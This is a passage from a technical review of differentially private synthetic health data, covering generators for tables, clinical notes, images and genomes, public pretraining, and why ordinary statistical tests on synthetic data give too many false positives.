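Ghasemizade and colleagues concluded that ε = 5 was a good compromise and that ε = 1 did too much damage. This seems reasonable for predicting stress, but it overstates how well ε = 5 preserves the effect of sleep. At ε = 5 the estimated effect has the right sign but is only about a third of the right size, and at ε = 1 more sleep appears to increase stress.

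The estimates also do not improve steadily as ε rises. The estimate at ε = 20 is nearly exact, but those at 50 and 100 are worse. The team made one synthetic version of each table at each ε, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The privacy guarantee may be weaker than it looks. Students filled in a survey every week, so each student has several rows, but standard AIM protects only one row. Ghasemizade and colleagues do not state whether their ε covers a row or a student. If it covers a row, a student with ten weekly rows has an ε of 50 instead of 5.

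### A synthetic control group

Some cancer drug trials give every patient the new drug and compare their survival with that of earlier patients in a health registry. *Synthetic data as external control arms in scarce single-arm clinical trials* (Elvatun, Knoors and colleagues, 2025) tested whether synthetic patients could replace the registry patients.

One study used Norwegian data on advanced lung cancer, with 397 patients on chemotherapy as the control group and 248 on the newer drug pembrolizumab. It trained DP-GAN, PATE-GAN and PrivBayes on the control group at ε = 10, along with two versions of CTGAN without DP. It then compared each synthetic control group with the real pembrolizumab patients.

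Before training, the team grouped age and survival time into ranges. Afterwards, they replaced each range in the synthetic data with a random value within it, using a noisy mean and standard deviation. This appeared to help every generator, and it improved both fidelity and measured privacy. With so few patients, exact ages and survival times mostly add detail that a generator can't learn reliably.

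PrivBayes, PATE-GAN and the standard CTGAN ranked best overall, and all three supported the same conclusion about the two treatments as the real data. PrivBayes's survival curve followed the real one closely for about 25 months, then fell slightly below it. This made the control group look slightly sicker, and the new drug slightly better, than they were. PATE-GAN's data had the opposite bias. DP-GAN did worst on fidelity and utility.

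More than three quarters of the columns were yes-or-no variables with fairly balanced answers, so even random guesses would have looked realistic. A simple survival comparison also requires much less of a generator than a prediction model does, because the comparison depends on how long the control patients lived and hardly at all on how their other characteristics relate to each other.

The privacy tests were weak. On one, an exact copy of the real control group scored almost as well as the synthetic data. Elvatun and colleagues say their evidence is not enough to conclude the data would be safe to release publicly.

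### Patients with many visits

A privacy guarantee that covers one visit is much weaker for a patient with many visits. If a generator treated each SPRINT visit as a separate record, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a participant with 12 visits would have an ε of 6 and a δ of about 0.006. That δ is 37 times the recommended maximum for 6,000 participants. The timing of visits can also be revealing, since someone who suddenly has weekly blood tests is probably ill. Ahmed (2026) therefore argues in *Differentially Private and Fairness-Audited Score Diffusion for Irregular Longitudinal Health Records* that the guarantee should cover a patient's whole history, including the gaps between visits and which measurements are missing.

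Ahmed built a generator that limits the size of each patient's complete history, calculates noisy averages and covariances over all patients, and generates new histories from those. Ahmed tested it on five simulated populations of 720 patients each, with ε = 12. The method predicted a rare deterioration in health slightly better than a simpler DP diffusion method, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two even simpler methods, one of them a DP Markov model, did better on the same measure.

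*Privacy-Preserving Generative Modeling and Clinical Validation of Longitudinal Health Records* (Ballyk, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) added DP to TimeGAN, a GAN for data that changes over time, and trained it on real patient data from 421 people with chronic kidney disease and from 750 intensive-care records. The kidney data had seven measurements of kidney function over three years, plus six columns that stayed the same for each patient.

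To test the kidney data, they used it to predict which patients had diabetes:

| Training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.730 |
| TimeGAN without DP | 0.615 |
| DP-TimeGAN, ε = 50 | 0.577 |
| DP-TimeGAN, ε = 20 | 0.549 |
| DP-TimeGAN, ε = 10 | 0.501 |

At ε = 10, the synthetic data was no better than guessing. Even so, when kidney specialists rated from 1 to 5 how likely each profile was to be a real patient, the DP records averaged 4.4 and the real ones 3.3. All the specialists judged every DP record they saw to be realistic, but they agreed on only 14% of the real ones.

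There were only 25 profiles, so these figures are rough. But a noisy generator probably produces mostly typical patients, while real patients often have an odd result or an erratic course. High ratings from doctors, including the SPRINT ratings, are therefore weak evidence that synthetic data is useful.

The stated ε also appears to leave out part of the model. Ballyk and colleagues added noise only when training the discriminator. TimeGAN has other networks that also learn from real records, and every synthetic record passes through two of them. Even if ε covered the whole model, a value of 10 or more would provide almost no formal protection.

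In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) argue that DP may be unnecessary if the hospital has enough patients. They trained four generators without DP on up to 21,057 intensive-care stays from 16,320 patients. Their attacks did no better than chance against generators trained on more than 500 stays. They conclude that DP would reduce utility without improving privacy much, though they did not test a DP generator.

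Their control experiment weakens this conclusion. They gave the attacks the actual training data in place of synthetic data, which should have made the task easy. Two of the attacks on the time series still failed with more than 250 records, and a third had fallen to chance at 16,000. If an attack fails even when given the training data, its failure on synthetic data doesn't show that the synthetic data is safe.

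Zhumagambetov and colleagues also found that reference data from other hospitals helped an attacker as much as data from the same hospital. A hospital therefore can't protect itself just by keeping the rest of its records secret.

### Why some tables work and others don't

PrivBayes did well on data from 397 lung cancer patients at ε = 10, but DataSynthesizer, which uses the same algorithm, did badly on data from 1,925 Alzheimer's participants at the same ε. The type of column probably explains most of the difference.

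With 18 columns and two parents for each variable, PrivBayes measures 16 three-variable tables. If it uses half of its privacy budget on these tables, at ε = 10 the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of about 9 people. Three yes-or-no variables form a table with 8 cells, so 397 patients average about 50 per cell, and the noise does limited harm. Three continuous variables divided into ten ranges each form a table with 1,000 cells, so 1,925 participants average only about 2 per cell.

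PrivBayes then sets negative counts to zero, which removes about half the noise but leaves all the positive errors. In the larger table, these add up to roughly 3,000 imaginary participants, spread evenly over the cells. They outnumber the real ones, which fits the flattened distributions that Winzell and colleagues saw. At ε = 100 there would be at most about 300 imaginary participants, and DataSynthesizer's results were much better.

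Extra columns make this worse, because more tables have to share the privacy budget. When Winzell and colleagues replaced seven brain scan measurements in ADNI with 35 finer-grained ones, utility fell for DataSynthesizer at ε = 100 and for TableDiffusion.

Extra columns do less harm if they repeat the same information. SPRINT had twice as many columns as ADNI, but they were three measurements taken 12 times, and a participant's blood pressure at one visit predicts the next reading well. Neural networks may suit such data, as Chen, Gong and Wang found that they suited tables with strongly correlated columns.

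The results also depend on which test is used. At ε = 50, DataSynthesizer's data predicted diagnosis in ADNI with an AUC of 0.843, close to the 0.869 from real data, but predicted amyloid with an AUC of only 0.679. Several cognitive tests and brain measurements provide evidence about diagnosis, so errors in individual columns partly cancel out, as they do when a classifier combines hundreds of genes. Amyloid status probably depends more on a few measurements from spinal fluid, and noise in those is harder to offset. Similarly, the students' data at ε = 5 preserved the overall prediction of stress but lost most of the effect of sleep.

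The number of patients may matter most for neural networks. At the same ε and training settings, DP-SGD's average gradient would be 14 times as noisy with the 421 kidney patients as with SPRINT's 6,000 participants. With the 16,320 intensive-care patients in Zhumagambetov and colleagues' study, it would be less than half as noisy as with SPRINT. However, none of these studies trained a DP generator on a cohort that large.

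## Does pretraining on public data help with clinical notes and images?

Pretraining on public data has made DP generators much better at producing images, including medical ones. It also lets them write readable clinical notes, but so far those notes have been useful mainly for simple tasks.

### Why pretraining reduces the damage from noise

A language model that starts from random weights has to learn English, medical vocabulary and the layout of a discharge summary before it can learn anything about a hospital's patients. If it learns all of this from the patients' notes, every step uses up privacy budget. Pretraining on public text lets it learn the general part without using any of that budget. It then only has to learn how the private notes differ from public text, which takes fewer updates, so DP-SGD needs less noise for the same ε.

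*Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) argued early on that pretraining on public data made DP language models possible. The effect on images is also large. Dockhorn and colleagues trained a DP diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, and got an FID of 97.7 (lower is better). In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023), Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues pretrained a larger model on ImageNet, a public photo collection, then trained it further on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 and got an FID of 9.8.

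### DP fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on new data, in this case with DP-SGD. Many researchers freeze the original weights and train only a small number of added ones. The usual method for language models is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA,

where B has only a few columns and A only a few rows. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. With four columns in B and four rows in A, DP-SGD has to train only 16,000.

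The length of the noise vector in DP-SGD grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained only about 530,000 parameters added to a 1-billion-parameter model, which makes the noise more than 40 times shorter than if they had trained the whole model. The benefit is probably smaller than this suggests, since much of the extra noise would have been harmless.

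A larger pretrained model can even be an advantage. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 at ε = 6.8. Scores for the generated text rose steadily with model size, from 38.5 to 43.8, compared with 48.1 without DP.

Researchers control what the model writes about by putting labels, such as diagnosis codes, at the start of each training note. After training, they give the model a code and it writes a matching note. This training requires access to the model's weights. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) points out that companies offer some of the most advanced models, such as GPT-5, only through an online interface, so hospitals can't fine-tune them with DP.

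### Private Evolution

Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, proposed a method that never trains the model. Private Evolution only asks it for samples and uses the private records to choose among them:

1. Ask the model for a set of random samples.
2. Use a public network to convert the samples and the private records to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar items.
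3. For each private record, give one vote to the nearest sample.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every sample's vote count, and set counts below a threshold to zero.
5. Draw samples at random in proportion to their noisy counts.
6. Ask the model for variations on the drawn samples, and repeat from step 2.

Each record contributes one vote, so the sensitivity is 1 regardless of the model's size. Running T rounds with noise of standard deviation σ has the same privacy loss as running one round with σ/√T. For example, with ten rounds and σ = 10, ε is about 1.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

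Voting works best with many records. If 50,000 patients vote on 500 samples, each sample gets 100 votes on average, and noise of 10 votes does little harm. With 5,000 patients, the average is 10 votes, the same size as the noise.

The company that runs the model sees only synthetic samples, which the guarantee already covers, so the hospital doesn't have to trust the company with patient data. On CIFAR-10, which resembles the ImageNet photos used for pretraining, Private Evolution reached an FID below 7.9 at ε = 0.67, while the earlier fine-tuning method needed ε = 32. But Private Evolution can't teach the model anything new. According to *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025), it falls far behind training-based methods when the private data differs greatly from what the model usually produces.

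### Clinical notes

Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, tested DP fine-tuning on notes from MIMIC-III, a version of the Boston intensive-care database, and on social workers' notes from a US county's child protective services. They used LoRA on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They then trained classifiers on the synthetic notes and tested them on real ones. The table gives the F1 scores:

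| Task | Real notes | Synthetic, no DP | Synthetic, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, 3 most common diagnosis codes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| MIMIC-III, 5 most common | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| MIMIC-III, 10 most common | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Child protection, 5 types of note | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

DP barely reduced performance with three codes but reduced it much more with ten, especially for the rarer codes. The F1 score, averaged with equal weight for every code, fell from 0.67 with real notes to 0.40 with DP. The gap in error rates between ethnic groups also grew, from 0.20 with real notes to 0.23 with synthetic notes and 0.30 with DP, where 0 means equal error rates.

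Another task was to work out which words in a note refer to the same person or thing. This requires text that stays consistent from one sentence to the next. The F1 score was 0.55 with real notes and 0.44 with synthetic notes, whether or not the synthetic notes were generated with DP, so the noise added for DP was not the main cause of the drop.

Names and other identifiers still appeared in the DP notes. For the child protection data, Ramesh and colleagues found 1,555 short phrases that contained a real identifier with its original neighbouring words, compared with 4,970 without DP. If the guarantee covers one note, this is consistent with it, because the same name can appear in many notes. MIMIC-III has over 2 million notes from a little over 40,000 patients, or about 50 per patient, so a note-level guarantee can be very weak for the patient.

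Dufour and Duncan set a harder task, predicting the 50 most common diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter generator on 44,778 discharge summaries, then trained a smaller classifier on the same number of synthetic summaries. They compared this with two other ways to train the classifier with DP. The first runs DP-SGD directly on the real notes. The second, distillation, splits the privacy budget between a generator and a large classifier. The large classifier labels the generator's notes, and the small one learns from those labels.

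| ε | Synthetic notes | DP-SGD on real notes | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.220 | 0.258 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.228 | 0.279 | 0.289 |
| 6 | 0.222 | 0.304 | 0.330 |

Training on real notes without DP gave an F1 of 0.521. Based on the reported code frequencies and error rates, a classifier that assigned all 50 codes to every note would score between 0.14 and 0.25. The classifier may therefore have learned almost nothing from the synthetic notes.

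Dufour and Duncan conclude that the synthetic text lacks the clinical detail needed for coding. Their distillation result suggests that the labels are also a problem. At ε = 6, distillation reached 0.330 with notes from a generator that had only half the privacy budget. The generator probably often wrote notes that did not match the codes it was given, and relabelling them with a DP classifier helped. A hospital could also relabel synthetic notes this way before publishing them.

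The best results come from *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (Wu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025). Its method, Term2Note, writes full-length discharge notes one section at a time, using a list of medical terms for each section. More than half of the real notes contained a term found in no other note, so the terms need protection too. Term2Note adds noise to the terms' embeddings, and a model trained on public data turns the noisy embeddings back into terms. A language model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned with DP on 122,000 notes from MIMIC-IV, then writes several versions of the note, and Term2Note keeps the most fluent one.

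Writing each note section by section made the biggest difference. When the model wrote the whole note at once, the similarity to real notes fell from 0.53 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues tested the synthetic notes by predicting which of 20 broad diagnosis groups applied to each patient. When DP covered both the terms and the notes, F1 was 0.52 at ε = 2, 0.55 at ε = 5 and 0.52 at ε = 8, compared with 0.57 for real notes. At ε = 8, ordinary DP fine-tuning scored 0.49 and a text version of Private Evolution scored 0.41, even though neither method protected the diagnosis codes used as prompts.

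These scores look close to those from real data, but the test was small. It used 204 notes, so each classifier trained on only about 163, and even the classifier trained on real notes was weak. Term2Note scored 0.49 without DP, lower than with it, which suggests that chance accounts for much of the difference between settings. *Controllable Synthetic Clinical Note Generation with Privacy Guarantees* (2024) also reports only minor losses from DP and little change with ε. Such a flat result may mean either that the noise does no harm or that the test can't detect the harm.

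Three physicians compared 412 pairs of notes and much preferred Term2Note to Private Evolution. Two physicians also looked for clinical errors in 20 notes each. One found no problems in 45% of them. The other found mistakes such as a note that described omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, as an antibiotic. Notes with errors like this may still be good enough to train a classifier of broad diagnoses, but not to study how patients were treated.

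### Medical images

The best-known result for medical images is on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes, some of which contain cancer. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues took the model they had pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it at ε = 10 on 302,436 images from three hospitals. A classifier trained on the resulting synthetic images was 91.1% accurate on real images from another hospital. A classifier trained with DP directly on the real images reached 90.5%, and the best one trained without DP reached 96.5%.

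They trained all 80 million parameters, but used batches of 16,384 images and only 200 updates. With σ = 1, which is enough noise for ε = 10, the noise vector would be about 0.55C long, where C is the clipping limit. They also concentrated training on medium levels of diffusion noise. A pretrained model can already remove slight noise from any kind of image, but at medium levels it must have learned what lymph node tissue looks like.

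The result is impressive but limited. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the task was a single yes-or-no question. The team also chose its training settings by comparing the output with the private images, but didn't count this comparison toward the privacy loss. The privacy guarantee covers only one image, while a single patient's slide can be cut into thousands of images.

On the same data, Lin and colleagues reached 80.3% accuracy with Private Evolution at ε = 10, using a model trained only on everyday photos. This is well above the 50% expected from guessing but far below what fine-tuning achieved. They conclude that fine-tuning is better when a hospital has plenty of data and no public model was trained on similar data.

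For chest X-rays, the evidence is mostly about classifiers. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites a later study that pretrained classifiers on public photos and fine-tuned them with DP on two X-ray collections. The classifiers were nearly as accurate as the best non-private models. This suggests that pretraining carries over to X-rays, but generating a whole X-ray is harder than labeling one.

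Work on generating chest scans often addresses privacy in ways that provide no DP guarantee. For example, *CheXGenBench* (2025) compares X-ray generators trained on 237,388 images and measures the risk of re-identifying patients. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) filters the latent variables from which it generates CT images.

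### Objections to public pretraining

Tramèr and colleagues agree that public pretraining raises accuracy, but they object to calling the resulting models private. Data on the web may be sensitive, and people may have posted it for another purpose or not known it was there. For example, GPT-2 could complete the phone number of a real person, who had included it with documents sent to the government. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP on its customers' messages, the model could still reveal that number, because the guarantee covers only the messages. Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully selected data or on data whose owners have agreed to this use.

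Lin and colleagues reply that whoever published the pretraining data or trained on it is responsible for it. They add that a hospital that has never shared its records can be sure no public model was trained on them. This seems a good answer for the hospital's own patients, but it doesn't help the people whose data came from the web.

It also doesn't apply to MIMIC, which many researchers have used for years. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that some of its notes may have reached their model's pretraining data indirectly. If so, the stated ε would not cover those copies, and the synthetic notes would look better than notes generated for a hospital whose records had stayed private.

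Tramèr and colleagues also argue that the usual tests overstate how useful pretraining is. Every category in CIFAR-10 is also in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has little left to learn from the photos treated as private. CLIP, a model trained on images from the web, labels 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without using any CIFAR-10 training data, which amounts to ε = 0. Medical data may be very different. A similar model scored only 59.6% on a set of lymph node images, where guessing would give about 50%.

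The Camelyon17 result is fairly strong counterevidence, because it shows that DP fine-tuning can work well on exactly this kind of image. *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (2023) also found that pretraining helped on three datasets where the public and private tasks differed greatly, beating DP training from scratch by up to 67%. The X-ray study is weaker evidence, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, because it did not compare its results with training from scratch.

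The objection is still somewhat persuasive for clinical notes. The child protection notes had never been public, and DP reduced utility more on them than on the easiest MIMIC task. However, Ramesh and colleagues think the link between these notes and their labels was also harder to learn.

Another objection is that the best pretrained models are too large to run on personal devices, so people have to send their data to a company to use them. This matters less for synthetic data, because the recipients only need the finished records. The hospital can also do its own fine-tuning. Dufour and Duncan trained their generator and classifier in about 15 hours on workstation graphics cards.

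### DNA and gene expression

Researchers have hardly tried this approach on genomic data. The closest example is by Belfiore, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin (2025), in *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models*. They used DP-SGD to train language models on chromosome 22 variants from 2,504 people in the 1000 Genomes Project, a rare use of DP neural networks on genotypes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and trained a 12-million-parameter model from scratch.

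Pretraining did not help. GPT-2 memorised more of the training data and repeated itself more, and Belfiore and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small for GPT-2. None of the models reproduced the statistics of the real data, and they often placed variants outside the chromosome's actual range. Belfiore and colleagues report results for the smaller model at ε = 1, but a chromosome is far too long for such a model to process at once, so the privacy guarantee may cover only one stretch of sequence. In that case, the guarantee for the whole person is much weaker.

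Starting from GPT-2 was not a real test of pretraining for genomics, because GPT-2 was pretrained on web pages, which contain almost no information about linkage disequilibrium. A model pretrained on public genomes would be a better starting point.

For gene expression, Giledereli and colleagues included a language-model method, Cell2Sentence, in their comparison of single-cell generators, but trained it without DP. Public archives hold plenty of expression data, and a model pretrained on it might already have learned which genes tend to be active together. That could help it reproduce co-expression, which DP generators trained from scratch have failed to do. Private Evolution might also be worth trying, but it needs an embedding that places similar patients close together. Lin and colleagues warn that good public embeddings, which are common for images, may not exist for other kinds of data.

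## Do analyses of the synthetic data reach the right conclusions?

Most tests of DP generators measure how well a model trained on synthetic data makes predictions about real patients. Medical researchers more often want to know whether two groups differ, and they report a p-value or a confidence interval. An ordinary statistical test on DP synthetic data often gets this wrong, usually by finding differences that don't exist. Statisticians can correct the problem for some count-based generators, but apparently not yet for neural networks trained with DP-SGD.

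### Why an ordinary test goes wrong

A statistical test compares the difference between two groups with the difference that chance alone would produce. It calculates the chance difference partly from the number of records, assuming that each record is a new patient drawn from the population. But synthetic records all come from a model fitted with added noise to a limited set of patients, so they share that model's errors.

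Suppose that a hospital has 250 patients who carry a variant and 250 who do not. In the wider population, 20% of both groups develop a complication, so the variant has no effect. The hospital adds noise to the table of variant and complication at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which means a standard deviation of about 9.7 patients in each of the four cells. It then draws 500 synthetic patients from the noisy table. Three independent errors affect the difference between the two complication rates:

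| Source of error | Typical size (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Which 500 real patients the hospital happened to have | 3.6 |
| Privacy noise | 4.5 |
| Which 500 synthetic patients the model happened to produce | 3.6 |
| All three together | 6.8 |

An ordinary test uses a standard error of 3.6 points, so any difference above about 7 points counts as significant. The true standard error is 6.8 points, which raises the false positive rate from the intended 5% to about 30%. Even without privacy noise, the rate would be 17%, because the test accounts for only one of the two random draws.

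Generating more records makes this worse. With 5,000 synthetic patients, the test allows for an error of only 1.1 points, but the errors from the real patients and the noise are as large as before, so the false positive rate rises to about 70%.

In *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families*, Asiaee and Pal (2026) found the same pattern in simulations. They estimated an average from 1,000 records, added noise to it, generated synthetic data from the result and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals. The intervals contained the true average only 15% of the time at ε = 0.1, 68% at ε = 1 and 83% at ε = 10. Even without the added noise, the figure would be about 83%, because ordinary intervals don't account for both the chance variation in sampling the real records and that in generating the synthetic ones. In another test, the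 share of intervals containing the true value fell from 69% to 14% when they made the synthetic dataset 50 times as large as the real one.

### The synthetic discoveries study

Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?*, measured how often this happens with five generators. They mainly used the Mann–Whitney U test, which is the same as the Wilcoxon test used on gene expression.

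Two of the generators were already familiar: Private-PGM and a GAN, in this case one with 500 discriminators that each saw 40 records. MWEM is a practical version of private multiplicative weights. The perturbed histogram adds noise to the number of patients in each cell, sets negative counts to zero and turns the counts directly into records. The smoothed histogram adds no noise to the counts. To produce m synthetic records, it picks a cell for each one with probability proportional to

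(number of real patients in the cell) + 2m/ε.

To measure false positives, the team simulated two groups from the same bell curve, 1,000 times for each setting. To measure power, the chance of detecting a real difference, they simulated groups whose averages were one standard deviation apart. The simulated datasets had 50 to 20,000 records, and ε ranged from 0.01 to 10 (1 to 10 for the GAN). For comparison, they ran a DP version of the Mann–Whitney test directly on the original data.

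They then looked for two known differences in real patients. One was in prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker, between 242 men with high-risk prostate cancer and 258 with low-risk or benign disease. The other was in body mass index between people with and without cardiovascular disease, in a dataset of 70,000 people.

| Method | False positive rate (should be 5%) | Power |
|---|---|---|
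| DP test on the original data | About 5% at every ε and size | Best overall; usually found the PSA difference at ε of 1 or more |
| Smoothed histogram | Valid at every ε, with 20,000 original records | Acceptable for body mass index only at ε of 5 or more |
| Perturbed histogram | Too high below ε = 5, or below ε = 1 with 20,000 records | Good at ε of 5 or more |
| Private-PGM | Too high below ε = 5, or below ε = 1 with 20,000 records | Good at ε of 5 or more |
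| MWEM | Too high even at ε = 10 | Not meaningful |
| DP GAN | Very high, and higher still as ε rose | Not meaningful |

Power means little when false positives are common, because a method that nearly always reports a difference will also report the real ones. In one simulated dataset of 500 records with no difference between the groups, the p-value was 0.90 on the original data and 0.00002 on synthetic data from the perturbed histogram at ε = 0.1.

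The smoothed histogram avoids such errors because it adds the same amount to every cell, which dilutes a difference but can't create one. It also produced at most 1,000 records from 20,000, so the original data contributed little chance error. But the dilution can be severe. Dividing body mass index into 24 ranges gives 48 cells for the two groups. For 500 synthetic records at ε = 1, the method adds 1,000 to each cell, for a total of 48,000 imaginary people added to 20,000 real ones. At ε = 5, the total is only 9,600.

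The GAN's false positives are harder to explain. Montoya Perez and colleagues saved each network at several points in training, so a larger ε also meant more training. Longer training may have made the GAN exaggerate small differences between the groups more.

Another experiment used simulated patients with six variables and added a t-test, a median test and a chi-squared test. False positives were common with all of them unless ε and the dataset were both large. The generators added false differences, which often made real differences seem easier to find in the synthetic data than in the original.

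The simulations with two variables may exaggerate the problem for the histogram methods, because the team deliberately tested an extreme case. They divided the values into 100 ranges, which left many cells nearly empty. But the GAN result, which matters most for deep generators, did not depend on those ranges.

### Allowing for the noise

When a hospital publishes noisy statistics and states how much noise it added, researchers can include that noise in their calculations. For an average over n patients, Asiaee and Pal replace the usual variance s²/n with

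s²/n + σ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the patients' values and σ that of the noise. In their simulations of averages, the corrected 95% intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time at every ε from 0.1 to 10. The correction reduces power, however. At ε = 1 with 1,000 records, it detected a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation 48% of the time, compared with 87% without DP. It also worked less well for counts of events, where coverage fell to 77% with 500 records at ε = 0.1. *Differentially Private Linear Regression and Synthetic Data Generation with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) extends this kind of correction to linear regression.

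These formulas cover particular analyses. Räisä, Kaski and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, developed a more general method that generates several synthetic datasets:

1. The hospital adds noise once to a chosen set of tables.
2. It works out which population distributions could plausibly have led to those noisy tables, given the known amount of noise.
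3. It picks one of these distributions at random, generates a synthetic dataset from it, and repeats this many times.
4. The researcher runs the same analysis on every dataset and averages the estimates.
5. The researcher calculates the variance of that average as (1 + 1/M)·b − v.

Here M is the number of datasets, b is the variance of the estimates across datasets, and v is the average variance from the ordinary analysis. The extra datasets don't weaken the privacy guarantee, because of the post-processing property.

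In the variant example, b would be about 6.8², or 46, and v about 3.6², or 13. With many datasets, the corrected standard error is therefore √(b − v), or about 5.8 points. This includes error from the privacy noise and from the chance selection of real patients, while the error from drawing synthetic patients averages out.

Räisä and colleagues tested the new method on simulated data with three yes-or-no variables and on 46,043 people from the Adult census data. On the simulated data, its intervals were about the right width, while those from Private-PGM and PrivBayes were too narrow even at ε = 100. On the census data, it was the only method tested whose intervals were properly calibrated throughout, and at ε = 1 they were not much wider than intervals from the real data.

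However, it handles only categories or numbers divided into ranges, and it took up to ten hours on the census data, compared with 15 seconds for Private-PGM. The hospital also has to measure the tables that the later analysis needs.

A test on treatment effects shows that a valid interval may contain little information. In *Workload-Preserving Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Causal Inference via Maximum-Entropy Calibration*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) chose tables that compare treated and untreated people with similar characteristics, then used several synthetic datasets in the same way. At ε of 1 or less, their 95% intervals contained the true effect 99.8–100% of the time on four datasets. Intervals from ordinary analyses of synthetic data contained it at most 35.2% of the time.

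But the valid intervals were 34 to 300 times as wide. One dataset, of 11,400 pairs of twins, was used to estimate how being the heavier twin affects the risk of death within a year. At ε = 1, the new method gave valid intervals, but its estimate was typically off by 22 percentage points. MST, a standard count-based method, was off by 2.3 points, but its intervals contained the true effect only 35% of the time. Fidelity scores did not predict which methods would estimate effects accurately or give valid intervals.

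### Correcting deep generators

For simpler models, statisticians can account for the randomness in sampling both the real and the synthetic records by multiplying the standard error by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of synthetic records and n the number of real ones. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere et al., 2023) found that analyses of data from deep generators still produced too many false positives after this correction, even without DP.

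A neural network can fit the data well overall and still get a particular average wrong. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which CTGAN's error in average age hardly shrank as the number of patients rose from 50 to 5,000. An ordinary estimate would have become ten times as precise. Confidence intervals narrow as patients are added, so those from the synthetic data became less reliable in larger studies.

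To fix this, they adjust the synthetic data for a planned analysis. For an average, they generate about a million records from the trained network, subtract the average of those records from the real patients' average, and add the difference to every synthetic value. For a treatment effect estimated by regression, they similarly adjust each synthetic patient's outcome. Errors in average age then shrank at the normal rate, but CTGAN's intervals for the treatment effect were still somewhat too narrow.

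They also tried this on the International Stroke Trial, treating its 19,285 complete records as the whole population. In that population, the death rate at six months was 0.9 percentage points lower with aspirin. They repeatedly drew 500 patients, trained a generator and estimated the difference. In the first 15 repetitions, seven of the intervals from unadjusted synthetic data missed the true value, while none of the adjusted intervals did.

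This is a clear improvement, but neither generator used DP. The adjustment uses the exact average of the real patients, so adding it to a DP generator would break the privacy guarantee unless the hospital added noise to that average. With 250 patients in each arm and noise of 9.7 deaths, each death rate would be off by about 4 percentage points, more than four times the effect of aspirin. Decruyenaere and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs to be extended to DP. The method also requires the hospital to know in advance which analyses researchers will run.

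*GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* (2025) proposes publishing summary statistics from the real data with the synthetic records, so that researchers can make the correction themselves. Those statistics would need noise too. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) points out, however, that clipping extreme values biases an average in a way that no correction can undo without violating DP. For example, if a hospital caps every bill at $100,000 before averaging, the noisy average contains no information about how far the largest bills exceeded the cap.

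The main difficulty with a generator trained with DP-SGD is that noise enters thousands of gradient updates, so there is no simple formula for its effect on an estimate such as the difference between two death rates. Räisä and colleagues expect that extending their approach beyond noisy tables will be much harder. A network like MargNet, which learns only from noisy tables, may be a better place to start because the noise in those tables is known.

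### Checking results on the real data

Another approach is to use synthetic data only for exploration. A researcher writes and tests the analysis on synthetic records, then sends the final code to a secure service at the hospital, which runs it on the real records and returns the result. False differences created by the generator should then disappear.

The DP Mann–Whitney test in the synthetic discoveries study gives an idea of how well such a service could work. Montoya Perez and colleagues report that this test always outperformed tests on synthetic data and recommend DP analysis of the original data when researchers need only a few planned tests.

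But each check uses up some of the privacy budget. With the 500 prostate patients, the DP test usually found the PSA difference at ε = 1 but often missed it at lower values. If the hospital had set aside a total ε of 1 for checks, it could have run only one reliable test of this kind, though a larger hospital could run more.

Checking a finding against the patients used to train the generator also can't catch every error. If those patients happen to show a pattern that doesn't exist in the wider population, the generator may copy it and the service will confirm it. Only data from new patients, for example at another hospital, can rule that out. Still, for a finding that might affect treatment, checking the real data seems much safer than relying on a p-value from synthetic records, especially records generated by a neural network.

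### Which patients lose most?

Noise in a table of counts affects small groups most. If 20 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a rare disease and the noise is again 9.7 patients, the noisy count will usually fall between 1 and 39.

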